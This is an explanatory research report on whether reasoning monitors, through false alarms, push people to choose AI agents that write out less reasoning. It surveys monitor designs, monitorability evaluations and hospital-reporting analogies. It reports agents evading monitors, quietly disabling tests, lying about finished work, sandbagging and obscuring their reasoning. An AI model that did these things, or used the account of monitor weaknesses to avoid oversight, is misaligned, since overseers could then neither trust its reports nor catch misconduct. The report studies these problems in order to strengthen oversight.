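# Do reasoning monitors favour AI agents that reveal less of their reasoning?

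## What are reasoning monitors, and how might they affect which agents get used?

A reasoning monitor is a program, usually a language model, that reads the text an AI agent writes while it works and flags anything that looks wrong. AI companies run these monitors to catch agents that cheat, break rules or go beyond their instructions. An agent that writes out its reasoning gives a monitor more text to flag than an agent that writes little. The wordier agent could therefore cost more to supervise and annoy its users more, and people choosing between the two could gradually come to favour the less wordy one without intending to.

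### Agents and their written reasoning

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and read the results. The model works through a task by taking many such steps in a loop. A programmer might describe a bug to a coding agent, which then finds the relevant files, changes them and runs the tests.

Most current models write out their reasoning before or between their actions and final answer. Researchers call this *written reasoning* a chain of thought. People first prompted models to produce it, after finding that a model solved more problems when told to think step by step. Developers now train for it directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever habits led to high-scoring results. This training usually scores the result and ignores the reasoning, which is why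 OpenAI, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), likens the reasoning to private thought that nobody punishes.

Models also have a structural reason to write out their reasoning, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token (a word or a piece of one). Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through a token that the model has written and then reads again. If a problem needs more successive steps than the stack can perform, the model must therefore use its own text as working memory. It may also write out its reasoning on easier problems, although it doesn't need to.

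### What a monitor receives and what it sets off

A reasoning monitor receives an agent's written reasoning and the operator's instructions about what counts as a problem, often along with the user's request and a record of the agent's actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that it is now typical for one leading model to monitor another. The monitor can be less capable than the agent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the more capable o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks.

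The monitor returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If it returns a score, the operator picks a threshold, and anything above it becomes a *flag*, a signal that a piece of work needs blocking, rerouting or human review. Work below the threshold usually just goes into a log. Blocking stops an action before it takes effect, rerouting substitutes a safer action or sends the step elsewhere, and human review requires a person to read the record. Operators can also stack several checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers OpenAI uses for its own internal agents, which start with probes of the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, automated investigation and finally a human response.

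A monitor can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a flag on harmless work, and a *miss* is harmful work that the monitor does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless work that the monitor flags. For a given monitor, lowering the threshold for flagging work reduces misses but increases false alarms.

A *misuse classifier* is easy to confuse with a reasoning monitor. It filters users' conversations for dangerous requests or answers, such as instructions for a weapon. It is meant to guard against misuse by users, whereas a reasoning monitor is meant to guard against harm by the agent itself.

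An action-only monitor sees an agent's commands but not the reasoning behind them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one in an engineering post. Its classifier checks each action before the agent carries it out, first with a one-token yes or no and then, if the action is flagged, with a longer analysis. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because Anthropic strips out Claude's own messages beforehand. An agent therefore can't be flagged for reasoning it writes out, so the suspected advantage for agents that reveal less can't arise here. However, the classifier also has less information to judge by. In *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) calls action-only monitoring a floor, meaning that it works where a harmful action is plainly incriminating but is not enough by itself.

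### One harmless job, two agents

Suppose a programmer asks two coding agents, A and B, to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. One of the program's tests takes nine minutes to run. Both agents find the same faulty line, make the same change, run every test including the slow one, and report success. Along the way, A writes, "I could skip this test, but I should not," while B writes nothing. The monitor flags A, and an engineer spends fifteen minutes confirming that A didn't skip the test. B's work goes through without that check.

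The flag on A is a false alarm. If both agents had instead skipped the slow test and still reported that everything passed, the same flag would have caught real misconduct by A, but the monitor would have missed B's unless it detected the gap in the test log.

The monitor in the first story is not necessarily badly built. An operator has some reason to look when an agent writes a sentence like A's, because such a sentence can come right before the act it rules out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading a monitor in around 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in around 2%. In some of these cases, the agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

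Agent A is a *readable agent*, whose written reasoning is full and clear enough for a person or a monitor to follow. Agent B is a *terse agent*, which writes little, whether clearly or not. B's silence about a rounding error may only mean that the task took little thought. An *opaque agent* does much of its reasoning without text, or in text that others cannot follow, so it can write a lot and still be opaque. Deeper opacity comes from the model's design. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns about architectures that loop intermediate results back through the network without turning them into words, and about agents that send each other internal numerical states instead of messages.

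### Why researchers value written reasoning, and why they expect to lose it

The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues is a position paper whose authors come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and other organisations. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments and reports no flag rates of its own.

Its case for monitoring rests on two grounds. The first is necessity. If the gravest harms take long planning, and models have to do long planning in text, then the text will contain evidence of it. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Reading the reasoning has also exposed bad goals in models that had not yet acted on them, and faults in the tests that researchers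 were using. Propensity is much the weaker ground, since a model could stop writing out its reasoning without losing the ability to reason.

The authors call all this fragile and give several ways for it to break:

- Heavier reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from legible English, because nothing in a reward for correct results requires a human to be able to read the working.
- Developers could grade the reasoning itself, for brevity, style or inoffensiveness, and so loosen its connection to what the model is doing.
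- Pressure could leak in indirectly. Training the final answers to look good may also change the reasoning, since the same network produces both.
- New architectures could reason internally and need no text at all.

The third of these is the closest the paper comes to the side effect at issue here. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, this "might put evolutionary pressure" on written reasoning over successive training runs. They were considering how models are trained, though, not how customers or procurement offices choose them.

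They also declined to say whether developers should show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but visible reasoning might create legal and reputational risks, and a company would then be tempted to train its model to write reasoning that looks safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, does not recommend public disclosure, for much the same reason, and warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this access to a model's reasoning. The penalty here comes from human readers rather than a monitor, but the logic is similar, because a company that reveals more gives others more to complain about.

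Part of the predicted decline has since begun. While testing leading models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that oversight depends on. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

*Monitorability* is weakening. UK AISI's primer *The monitorability of frontier AI systems*, published on 2 December 2026, defines it as how well an observer can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as its operators intend. Written reasoning is only one kind of evidence under this definition, so an agent that writes little reasoning can still be fairly monitorable if its actions are revealing. OpenAI had earlier defined the term as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's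 behaviour, and added that it depends on both the monitor and the agent, so a better monitor or a clearer agent raises it. In the example above, an operator troubled by false alarms on agent A can therefore either replace the agent or improve the monitor, and only replacing the agent favours B.

### The argument in five links

The suspicion that monitors favour less readable agents is really a chain of claims, and it fails if any one of them does.

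1. More text brings more flags. When two agents do the same harmless work, the one that writes more of its reasoning draws more false alarms.
2. Flags cost something, whether in reviewers' time, delay, abandoned work or irritation.
3. Someone who chooses between agents bears that cost.
4. The available agents differ in readability, and are otherwise close enough for the cost of flags to matter.
5. Choices therefore shift towards terse or opaque agents.

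The result would be selection pressure, where people choose some agents over others without changing any model. This differs from training pressure, where rewards and penalties change the model itself.

None of the links is safe to assume. For example, how much a flag bothers users depends a lot on what it triggers. According to Korbak and colleagues, even a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can be useful where the model can easily retry the step. A retry that lasts a few seconds is unlikely to make anyone change supplier, but a flag that stops the work until a person responds is more disruptive. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returns to asking the user for manual approval when it cannot make progress after three blocks in a row or twenty across a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users would notice these interruptions, but the blocks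 come from a classifier that judges tool calls, so they are not evidence that readable reasoning causes more flags.

The time spent reviewing a monitor's flags may not affect which agent a company buys. One team may review the flags while another signs the contracts, and the buyers may not count the reviewers' hours when they compare agents. Or the vendor may run the monitor and cover the cost itself.

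As for the fourth, agents can differ only so far, because transformers need written reasoning as working memory. No transformer can do a hard enough task without it, so a buyer cannot choose an agent that does. But this limit is moving. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that stronger base models (models before reinforcement learning) and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written text. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. If so, quiet agents will become a real alternative on more tasks.

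People choose between agents at release, in daily use and at purchase, and they see different drawbacks at each stage. At release, a developer chooses which version of a model to put out, perhaps from several candidates, and may have counts of flags from internal testing. In daily use, a programmer with two or three agents available opens whichever one interrupts least, and probably never looks at a monitor's statistics. At purchase, an organisation compares products on price, performance and risk, and commits to one for a year or more.

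Selection could instead favour readable agents at any of these three places. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh monitorability scores when deciding what to train and deploy, and suggest returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less monitorable during training. A developer who followed that advice would be selecting for readable agents at the first of the three places. And a shift towards terse agents would not by itself show that monitors caused it, since text takes time and money to produce, and a buyer might prefer the terse agent on price alone.

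### The rival view

Readable reasoning might instead clear an agent of suspicion, so that its work needs less human review. In the invoicing example, the two agents might both open the file that controls which tests run, then close it unchanged before running the slow test. A writes that it is checking whether the time limit is long enough. This innocent explanation fits A's actions, so the monitor raises no flag. B gives no reason for opening a sensitive file, so the monitor sends B's work to the engineer.

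Some of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which ran 13 evaluations across 24 test environments and found that monitors did better when models reasoned at greater length. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning was also substantially more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. However, a monitor can do better on one of the study's main measures while raising more false alarms. That measure, the squared G-mean, is usually defined as the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean behaviour it lets pass. A monitor that catches 60% and passes 95% scores 0.57. One that catches 90% and passes 85% scores 0.77, although its false-alarm rate is 15% rather than 5%. So longer reasoning can make an agent more monitorable and still bring more false alarms on its harmless work, and the choice between the five-link argument and its rival depends on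 those false alarms.

The rival view also has a problem, because an explanation can look innocent and be untrue. Korbak and colleagues warn that written reasoning may look benign while the incriminating part happens inside the network. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If smooth explanations lower an agent's costs, they do so even when they are inaccurate. Both views could then be partly right. A monitor might flag agent A for admitting a temptation, but clear it for giving a tidy account of why it opened a file. Frank agents would then be at a disadvantage, however much they write.

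## How many false alarms does it take to change which agent is chosen?

The five-link argument predicts a shift towards terse agents but not its size. There seem to be no published measurements either, so this section starts from a small model with invented inputs. The model's results are only as reliable as those inputs, but it shows which quantities matter.

### Two agents and an imaginary monitor

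Suppose a monitor scans an agent's written reasoning one passage at a time, and every harmless passage has the same chance, p, of setting off a false alarm. A harmless task with n passages causes no false alarms with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, a readable agent that writes 50 passages per task sets off a false alarm on 4.9% of its harmless tasks, while a terse agent that writes 10 passages does so on 1.0%.

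Next, suppose that a task with a false alarm takes somebody 10 minutes to check, however many of its passages the monitor flagged. The readable agent then requires an average of about 0.39 minutes (23 seconds) more checking per task than the terse one. Each extra passage adds a little over half a second of checking on average.

Whether a difference of 23 seconds changes anyone's choice depends on how closely people compare agents. Economists often model such choices with the *logit* rule, which assumes that people tend to choose the better option but also have other reasons that look random from outside. Under this rule, the better agent's share of the work divided by the other's is exp(k × d), where d is the difference in value per task and k is how sensitive people are to it. At k = 0, people ignore the difference and each agent gets half the work. At k = 1 per minute, an agent that is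 one minute better per task gets 2.7 times the other's share. At this sensitivity, our difference of 0.39 minutes gives a ratio of 1.47, so the terse agent gets about 60% of the work.

That is a large shift for 23 seconds, and it comes mostly from the choice of k. The terse agent takes 51% with k = 0.1 and 98% with k = 10.

### Breaking even

So far, we have assumed that the two agents do equally good work. Suppose instead that the readable agent succeeds one percentage point more often, perhaps because writing out the steps helps it solve hard problems, and that each success is worth 60 minutes. It then gains 0.6 minutes per task and loses 0.39 to false alarms, so it comes out 0.21 minutes ahead and gets about 55% of the work.

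The two agents tie when

*extra success rate × value of a success = extra chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm.*

With these numbers, the readable agent needs to succeed only 0.65 percentage points more often to break even. If its advantage stays at one percentage point, the terse agent does better only when a false alarm takes up more than about 15.5 minutes, or when p rises above roughly 0.16%. The engineer in the invoicing example spent fifteen minutes checking agent A, which would leave the two agents almost tied.

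Explanations might also make each passage less suspicious, which is the rival view. If they cut the readable agent's chance of a false alarm from 0.1% to 0.02% per passage, its 50 passages would cause no more false alarms than the terse agent's 10.

The table changes one input at a time, with k fixed at 1 per minute.

| Change to the example | Agent ahead, and by how much per task | Terse agent's share |
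|---|---|---|
| None | Terse, 0.39 minutes | 60% |
| A false alarm costs 10 seconds | Terse, 0.01 minutes | 50% |
| A false alarm costs an hour | Terse, 2.33 minutes | 91% |
| The chooser bears a tenth of the checking cost | Terse, 0.04 minutes | 51% |
| The readable agent succeeds 1 point more often | Readable, 0.21 minutes | 45% |
| The readable agent succeeds 5 points more often | Readable, 2.61 minutes | 7% |

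False alarms matter most when the agents are nearly equal and each alarm is very disruptive. A five-point lead in success rate outweighs them, and they matter little if each one only triggers an automatic retry that takes a few seconds.

False alarms also matter more when the chooser can't see the benefit of readability. A programmer who gives each agent twenty tasks can expect about one false alarm from the readable agent and probably none from the terse one, but will learn almost nothing about a one-point difference in success rate. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 300 tasks per agent to tell a false-alarm rate of 4.9% from one of 1.0%, but about 25,000 to tell a success rate of 81% from one of 80%. Somebody who judges by experience will therefore notice the extra false alarms long before the extra successes. If they treat the unseen gain as zero, the terse agent's share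 of choices returns to 60%, even though it is now the worse choice.

In this model the gap is widest when p is about 4%, where the readable agent draws a false alarm on 87% of its tasks and the terse agent on 33%. At higher values of p, the gap shrinks because the monitor flags nearly every task by either agent. If each flagged passage needed its own 10-minute check, the gap would keep growing instead. An operator would presumably switch off the monitor long before p got that high.

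### How sensitive are real buyers?

No study has estimated k for false alarms, but there is some evidence on how buyers of AI models respond to price and delay. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so the economists could compare daily use while holding the model fixed. Use was about 1.1% lower when the price was 1% higher, but only 0.13% lower when the wait for the first word of the answer was 1% longer.

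Suppose the money and attention a buyer spends on a task are together worth 30 minutes. An extra 0.39 minutes raises that total by 1.3%. If buyers treated this like a price rise, they would use the readable agent about 1.4% less, which would move an even split to roughly 50.4% against 49.6%. k = 1 would then be far too high. The shift would be even smaller if buyers treated false alarms like slow responses, although a wait of a few seconds is a poor proxy for an interruption that needs a person.

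Even the price sensitivity figure may be too high for this purpose. OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured sensitivity comes from its algorithm rather than from customers. Switching hosts for one model is also easier than switching models. But the figure could be too low, because it is based on day-to-day variation and people may respond more over a year.

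*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, compared different models and found that use varied even less with price. A 10% lower price went with 0.5–0.7% more use. This figure is harder to interpret because better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price.

Treating the market as one open contest between two agents is also a problem, because the near-equal agents that compete most directly may often be successive versions from one developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that it replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes more generally that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another company's models. If this pattern holds, false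 alarms might affect how quickly customers move to a developer's new model more than which developer they buy from.

Users don't always get to choose an agent, either. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their use on one. For such firms, a 60% share for the terse agent in the logit model would mean that 60% of them settled on it, not that each firm gave it 60% of its work.

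A firm that chooses one agent for everybody could in principle weigh the extra false alarms against the extra successes. At 10,000 tasks a month, the readable agent in our example causes about 390 more false alarms, which take 65 hours to check, and achieves 100 more successes, which are worth 100 hours. But the firm has to compare both figures. If the security team logs the 65 hours while the 100 successes go unrecorded in everyone's ordinary work, the buyer sees only the time spent checking. If nobody logs the hours either, the false alarms don't affect the decision and the fifth link breaks.

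Averages can hide this kind of difference between choosers. Suppose 90% of choosers ignore false alarms and split evenly between the two agents, while the other 10% always choose the terse agent because it has fewer. The terse agent then gets 55% of the choices, and its lead comes entirely from that 10%. This group probably includes security teams and heavy users.

### Do false alarms add up passage by passage?

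The formula assumes that each passage triggers a false alarm independently of the others. But passages within one task share a subject, an author and a set of instructions, so their false alarms probably cluster.

Clustering of false alarms in certain tasks has little effect unless it is heavy. Suppose all the false alarms fall in a fifth of tasks, say those that touch passwords or test settings, and p within those tasks is 0.5%, so that the overall average stays at 0.1%. The readable agent then has false alarms on 4.4% of its tasks and the terse agent still on about 1.0%. If the false alarms all fall in one task in a hundred, where p is 10%, the readable agent's rate drops to 1.0% and the terse agent's to 0.65%, because the readable agent almost always has a false alarm on one of those tasks and the terse agent has one about two times in three. The difference between the agents falls to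 about two seconds per task, and the terse agent's share falls from 60% to 51%.

Many monitors also read a whole transcript and give one verdict, instead of judging each passage separately. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on the same texts in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They had eight language models look for errors in 237 solutions to hard physics questions, written in numbered steps by three leading models. In one condition, the monitor read the complete solution. In another, it saw the solution one step at a time, without the later steps, and flagging any step counted as flagging the whole solution, as in our formula.

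The published scores imply that the monitors wrongly flagged about 35% of the error-free solutions on average with either method, even though judging step by step gives a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. Fable 5, the most accurate monitor, wrongly flagged 3.3% step by step and 3.9% when it read whole solutions. The least selective, a DeepSeek model, wrongly flagged 82% and 92%. How readily a monitor calls something an error seems to depend on how much text it has to judge at once, so a per-passage rate measured in one setup can't simply be used in the formula for another.

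These monitors were looking for mistakes in physics, not for misbehaviour, so the 35% can't be used to estimate how often a monitor would flag a coding agent. The comparison also doesn't settle whether long solutions draw more false alarms than short ones, which the five-link argument needs. But on the same texts, the worst of these monitors raised more than twenty times as many false alarms as the best. In our model, an agent that writes five times as much draws only about five times as many. An operator with too many false alarms may therefore gain far more from changing the monitor than from changing the agent.

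A second experiment by Yeadon and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that passages are independent. They showed seven of the monitors error-free solutions along with a wrong answer labelled as known to be correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor flagged a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. A monitor that has an outside reason to expect a problem will apparently find a passage to flag. These false alarms depend on what else the monitor has been told, so an agent can't avoid them just by writing a shorter explanation.

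### Hospitals that report more

Hospital regulators have faced a similar problem. Staff in England's National Health Service report incidents that harmed or could have harmed patients, and the regulator looks at each hospital's reporting rate. A high rate could mean that a hospital is dangerous or that its staff are more willing to report incidents.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed reports from 148 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. In 2011 the median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The reporting rate had essentially no correlation with mortality (−0.01) and no significant correlation with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). It was higher where staff said their trust encouraged reporting (correlation 0.26) and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents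 (−0.18).

The reporting rate also correlated significantly with whether staff had *reported* an incident in the past month (0.18), but not with whether they had *seen* one (0.09). You would expect this if the rate depended more on staff's willingness to report than on the number of incidents. But all these correlations are weak, and the last two are too close together for the difference to be strong evidence. The paper's summary also links more reporting to fewer legal claims, but its own tables show no significant link between claims and the overall rate. The paper has better support for its main advice, which is that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

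Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, found much the same in the reporting system's early years. Hospitals that reported more had a better safety culture, according to their staff, and better risk-management ratings. Reporting rates had no apparent link to mortality. A low count can be misleading. *Nurses’ Perception of Patient Safety Culture in a Referral Hospital* identified 214 adverse events related to nursing care at a large hospital in Valencia, none of which staff had entered in the official registry.

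A high number of reports can be a good or a bad sign, and has to be checked against other evidence to tell which. *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah* (2026) found that nurses who had reported more than 21 events rated their workplace's safety culture worse than those who had reported none. The study compared individual nurses, not hospitals, and nurses who file that many reports may work in units where a lot goes wrong.

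Blood clots come closer to the monitoring case, because the number recorded depends on how hard doctors look for them. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied American surgical patients in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*. The sample was 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals, according to the news service HealthDay. Hospitals with higher quality scores did more to prevent clots but recorded higher clot rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Hospitals that used more scans also recorded more clots.

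*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (2026), which pooled earlier studies, shows how much the number of recorded clots can depend on how often doctors scan for them. Doctors recorded clots in 5.5% of patients where they scanned only those with a clinical reason, 15.1% with one routine scan and 20.7% with scans twice a week. These were different groups of patients, and each of the two higher figures comes from a single study, so the scans may not explain the whole difference.

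Counts like these can cost hospitals money. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, cuts payments to the hospitals that score worst on a list of complications. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (2024) describes how officials calculate the score from billing claims and recorded infections, so a hospital that finds and records more can look worse. In the programme's first year, Medicare penalised 67% of hospitals with the top mark on an eight-point quality scale and 13% of those with the lowest. Some of that gap probably reflects sicker patients, since major teaching hospitals and those with complex cases were also more likely to be penalised. But a later comparison by Sankaran and colleagues, summarised in *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* (2022), found 9% mortality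 in both penalised and non-penalised hospitals. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, found that the programme had no significant effect on infections after two of the operations it targets.

The hospital evidence is therefore fairly good evidence that whoever exposes more to inspection can look worse without being worse. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Most of the extra clots were real, whereas our model includes only false alarms. Hospital staff can also learn that reporting brings trouble and stop reporting, which is closer to training pressure than to selection because the hospital itself changes. Medicare pays less to hospitals with high counts, but these studies don't follow patients between hospitals. An agent's users can switch far more easily than surgical patients can, so hospitals are a poor guide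 to how many users would switch.

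## Are agents that write out more of their reasoning flagged more often?

No published study appears to have tested this directly by taking the same harmless work, varying only how much reasoning the agent writes, and counting the flags. The nearest evidence is that monitors do better overall when agents reason at greater length, but this doesn't establish whether they flag harmless work more often. Other studies measure false alarms but not how length affects them.

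### Two effects of extra text

A monitor can mistake a rejected idea for a plan, as in the invoicing example, and it can misread hypotheticals and quotations in the same way. An agent fixing a login page might ask itself what an attacker would try, or copy out a threatening line from an email. On the rival view, written reasoning also gives the monitor innocent explanations for actions that look bad by themselves.

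Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. An agent that writes out more of its reasoning might draw more false alarms than a terse one on routine work, where the actions are plainly innocent and stray remarks about harm matter most. It might draw fewer on sensitive work, where the actions look risky and explanations matter most.

An innocent-looking explanation can also be false. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that rationalisation can mislead a monitor even without any intent to deceive.

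### How OpenAI scores monitorability

The main evidence on length comes from OpenAI, where Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, scored monitors with the squared G-mean mentioned earlier:

*g-mean² = share of the target behaviour that the monitor catches × share of clean runs that it passes.*

False alarms lower the second share. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The researchers rejected F1, a more common measure, because it changes with how often a model misbehaves, even when the monitor's accuracy stays the same.

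They built three kinds of test, and false alarms count differently in each.

In an *intervention test*, researchers change the prompt to see whether the model's answer changes. For example, they might add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The monitor then judges whether this hint influenced the model. Nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused, since the model would sometimes have picked D anyway. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%. A monitor that attributes at least that share of D answers to the hint gets the full score for detecting its influence.

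In some of this test's clean runs, the model didn't see the hint. In the others, it saw the hint but gave another answer. The score uses the geometric mean of the monitor's pass rates on these two types of run. The researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the hint even when it didn't, so the runs without a hint show how often the monitor finds an influence that doesn't exist.

A *process test* uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways, such as working out a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travelled. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor looks for one of those methods in its reasoning. Wrong answers can't serve as clean runs, because a model may choose a correct method and then make an arithmetic mistake. The researchers therefore set the second share to 1, so false alarms don't affect the score.

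An *outcome-property test* looks for behaviour that is evident from the results. For example, if a model's code passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated. Outcome-property tests are the most like everyday monitoring, and false alarms were common in them. Many of the scores look low, which Guan and colleagues attribute mostly to false alarms rather than misses. The exception was a set of tasks with broken tools or missing information, where some models lied about having finished and left no sign of it in their reasoning.

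Not all of these were really false alarms. In the sabotage tests, monitors often flagged agents that had tried to do damage and failed, and those runs were labelled clean. The researchers filtered out some of these cases. They hadn't tuned the monitors to a chosen false-alarm rate, and they expect a lower rate on ordinary work. They add, without giving figures, that false alarms haven't been a big bottleneck for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding agents. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from reasoning monitors in actual use and suggests that false alarms are manageable there.

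### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Guan and colleagues gave monitors an agent's reasoning alone, its actions and final answer alone, or everything. Monitors that saw everything generally did best, but the reasoning alone was much more useful than the actions and final answer alone. The link with length mentioned earlier appeared when the researchers ran the same models at several levels of reasoning effort.

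The same pattern appeared during training. In two large reinforcement-learning runs, the scores mostly rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the model wrote. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model mainly responded by writing far less, and its score dropped sharply. Later in training, some of its reasoning consisted of filler words such as "Weasel".

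These results don't isolate the effect of length, because a model that reasons for longer may also solve the task differently, misbehave in different ways or make fewer mistakes. One comparison partly deals with this by matching ability. A smaller model set to reason at length can perform about as well as a larger one set to reason briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. Guan and colleagues call this extra computing a *monitorability tax*. The two models still don't take identical actions, so the comparison can't show the effect of the extra text alone.

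Models with reasoning of similar length still differed in how easy they were to monitor, so length isn't the only factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative reasoning of the models tested but relatively informative actions. All the monitors were OpenAI models, and the reasoning of other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to interpret.

The researchers have since released most of the tests and corrected how they select problems for the intervention tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). The original method kept every problem where the hint seemed to have some effect. With only 30 runs in each condition, about half of the hints that have no effect will appear to have one by chance, and the monitor loses marks for missing an influence that didn't exist. The new method uses 60% of the runs to check that the effect is large compared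 with the noise, and calculates the score from the rest.

This correction removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in one model's training. The test was for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers. By that stage the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was making ordinary mistakes, so there was little for the monitor to detect. The revised scores track a model over time more reliably, but they still combine misses and false alarms into one number.

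### Better detection can come with more false alarms

A monitor's score can rise even when its false alarms also rise. Guan and colleagues note that their monitors often pass nearly all clean runs, so the score depends mostly on the share of bad behaviour they catch. In those cases, even doubling the false alarms barely changes the score.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad behaviour and flags 1% of clean runs when the reasoning is short, but catches 85% and flags 2% when the reasoning is longer. Its score, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, rises from 0.79 to 0.83 even though false alarms double. If one task in a thousand is harmful, reviewers have to check about 20 harmless tasks per thousand instead of 10, and they find one more harmful task per 20,000 tasks.

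These numbers are invented, and longer reasoning might just as easily reduce false alarms. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the reviewers would have half as much work, but the score would again barely change.

Some measures don't count false alarms. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score from an earlier benchmark, MonitorBench. The score depends only on how often the monitor detects an influence when there was one, so a monitor that always answered yes would get the maximum.

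A fairer comparison holds one kind of error constant. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, then compares how many harmful requests the monitor flags and the model refuses. To test the effect of length, researchers could set thresholds that catch the same share of bad behaviour in long and short reasoning, then compare the false alarms.

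OpenAI's three views are close to a suitable experiment, because the monitor evaluates an agent's work with and without its reasoning. Comparing each view's false-alarm rate on the same harmless runs would show whether seeing the reasoning makes the monitor more or less likely to flag an agent. But hiding an agent's reasoning from the monitor isn't quite the same as using an agent that writes none, since the hidden reasoning still shaped what the agent did.

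### What sets monitors off

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. Each of its 1,505 pairs contains a harmless and a misbehaving response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes breaking safety rules, giving in to a misleading suggestion, and gaming the task. In one gaming scenario, the prompt reveals that an automated reviewer reads the author's notes, so a model could raise its score by writing instructions there. The harmless response does the task properly instead. Only some of the responses include written reasoning.

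Miss rates among the 22 language models tested as monitors ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as widely. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), although a few did fairly well on both.

The instructions also varied: monitors were told either to give only a verdict, or to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they found and be conservative. The table shows the results for four of the monitors.

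| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with quotes | False alarms, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking the monitors for quotes reduced misses for all four but increased false alarms for three. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors read too much into responses with explicit, easily quoted text about misbehaviour. If so, a readable agent would be falsely flagged more often than a terse one, because it writes more that a monitor could quote. They didn't test this explanation by changing the length of the responses.

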